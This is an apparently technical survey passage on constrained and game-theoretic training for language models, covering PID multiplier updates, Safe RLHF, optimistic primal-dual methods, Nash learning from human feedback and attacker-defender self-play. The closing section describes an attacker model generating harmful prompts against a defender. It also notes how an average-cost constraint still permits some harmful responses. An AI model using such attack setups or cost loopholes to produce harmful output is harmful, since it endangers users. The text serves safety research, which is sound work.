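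In one test by Sohrabi and colleagues, a network had to classify CIFAR-10 images while using at most 30% of the weights in each constrained layer. With plain gradient ascent on the multipliers, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, wasting capacity, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Their controller kept every layer within 2 points of the limit, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. The controller is sensitive to noise because its proportional term passes each measurement error straight into λ. In a test with fairness constraints, the multipliers became unstable until the researchers averaged the measurements over time.

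The form of the update also affects stability. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains customer-service agents to keep compensation payments within a budget, and adds the three PID terms to the previous λ instead of setting λ equal to their sum. Each term therefore accumulates over time, so the "proportional" term acts as an integral, the "derivative" term as a proportional term, and the "integral" term as a double integral, which adds lag. For the cost x²/2 with the constraint x = 1, the continuous version without the derivative term diverges whenever K_I > K_P.

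### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between two responses, then trains a language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one training started from. A single reward has to combine helpfulness with safety, and the two can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

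Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Crowdworkers ranked responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness independently, and marked each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned a reward from the first ranking. Another learned a cost from the second ranking and the safety labels, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for safe ones. Training then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, with the multiplier update

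ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where J_C is now the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds the threshold.

The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes it change more slowly when it is small. For small steps, each update changes λ by about αλ²J_C. With α = 0.04, the value in the later rounds, a violation of 1 raises λ by 4% per update when λ = 1, but only by 0.4% when λ = 0.1. A multiplier that has fallen during a safe period therefore rises slowly after a new violation.

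Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find new dangerous prompts. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is based on pairwise wins.

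These gains reflect new prompts and new labels as well as the multiplier. Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier better by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In a convex problem, the constrained solution is also optimal under a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier, so adapting λ mainly saves the search for that weight. The comparison supports the adaptive multiplier as a practical way to set the balance, but it included no weights between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2, and does not prove that no fixed weight could match it.

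A model can also satisfy a constraint on average cost while giving some high-cost responses. Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but constrained the average instead because the stricter version was hard to train. In the last two rounds, the average had to be at most −3. A model with a cost of −4 on 97% of its responses and +20 on the rest would pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the separate objection that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its constraint. It replaces the constraint with one that must hold with high probability.

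*Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier in supervised fine-tuning, and takes a few gradient steps on the model for each multiplier update. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the average constraint and applies the same logarithmic update to models that also take images as input. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also keeps the average constraint, but leaves the weights frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

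### Optimistic multipliers for language models

If a policy could be any table of response probabilities, constrained RLHF would be a concave maximisation. The penalty for leaving the reference model is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This penalty makes the problem strongly concave in the policy, but the problem is still linear in λ. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove that the last iterate converges at a linear rate when both the policy and the multipliers are updated optimistically. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

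They motivate the method by noting that GDA diverges on bilinear problems, but the KL penalty makes constrained RLHF non-bilinear. In their own small example, the policy chooses between two responses. The first earns a reward of 1, but its probability p may be at most 0.3. The reference policy also has p = 0.3, and τ is 0.05. The solution is p = 0.3 with λ = 1. With both step sizes at 0.6, the optimistic method converges and the ordinary one does not.

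A calculation near the solution explains the failure. If both step sizes equal s, a simultaneous step multiplies areas by

1 − 0.05s + 0.21s²

when the policy moves by natural-gradient steps, the kind used in the theory. This exceeds 1 at s = 0.6, but it is below 1 for every s under about 0.24, and plain GDA then converges locally. Updating the policy first and then the multiplier, as practical methods often do, removes the s² term, so that version converges locally even at s = 0.6. The example therefore shows that optimism tolerates longer steps, and not that plain methods cannot converge.

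For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only that the last iterate gets within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on the error in each policy update and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They trained the policy with ordinary PPO and used optimistic updates only for the multiplier λ. These updates moved ln λ along 2g(t) − g(t−1), where g is the gradient, which amounts to applying the equal-gain controller discussed earlier to ln λ. The optimistic run satisfied the constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the plain run ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher on both reward and safety.

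Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that made the plain method unstable. Their learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF for the policy and at least twelve times for the multiplier. The experiment is good evidence that an optimistic multiplier makes training less sensitive to step size. However, they did not compare the methods at the usual settings, and they used the same reward and cost models for both training and evaluation.

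### Games over preferences

A reward model gives each response a score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as when 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the scores and treats alignment as a zero-sum game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose response people prefer wins. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the saddle-point policy on average. In the example, that policy gives each response with probability 1/3.

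The probability of winning is linear in each policy's table of probabilities, so this is a matrix game, in which the policies can cycle. Munos and colleagues add curvature by charging each player τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy μ. Their method, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy p with the reference,

p̃ proportional to p^(1−ητ)·μ^(ητ),

then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(η·w), where w is its chance of beating a response from p̃, and rescales. Let D be the KL divergence of the current policy from the solution of the regularised game. The saddle-point inequality for that game cancels the terms that cause rotation and leaves

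new D ≤ (1 − ητ)·(old D) + η²/8.

With step sizes of order 1/(τt), D is guaranteed to fall like 1/(τ²t) for the last iterate. In the example with a uniform reference and η = 1, each step near the solution increases the error by about 0.7% if τ = 0 and reduces it by about 4.4% if τ = 0.05.

The added curvature also shifts the solution toward the reference policy, unless that policy already solves the game, so a larger τ generally speeds convergence but increases bias. Look-ahead steps can remove the η² term when the win probabilities are exact, so the step size no longer has to shrink. These results apply to policies stored as tables of probabilities. A language model has far too many possible responses for a table, and the game is not convex-concave in the model's weights.

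### An attacker and a defender

Self-play can also train a model to resist harmful requests. An attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge scores the harm. Let f(x, y) be the average harm when defender x meets attacker y. A defender that refuses everything does no harm, so the min-max value is at most 0. At a saddle point (x*, y*),

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ 0 for every attacker y.

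The defender is then safe against every attacker the game allows, including those it never met in training.

This argument holds only if the judge recognises harm, and it covers only prompts that some permitted attacker could write. It also allows a defender that refuses everything. Rewarding helpful answers rules out that defender, but the value of the game then combines harm with helpfulness, so it no longer bounds harm alone.

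The other difficulty is reaching a saddle point. In adversarial training of image classifiers, the trainer can search for a new attack before every update. Here the attacker is itself a network that learns gradually, so its response lags behind changes in the defender, and the two models can keep adapting to each other without converging. The defender may lose its resistance to an old attack once the attacker stops using it, which lets the attacker return to it later. Training the defender against attackers chosen at random from a pool of earlier ones counters this.
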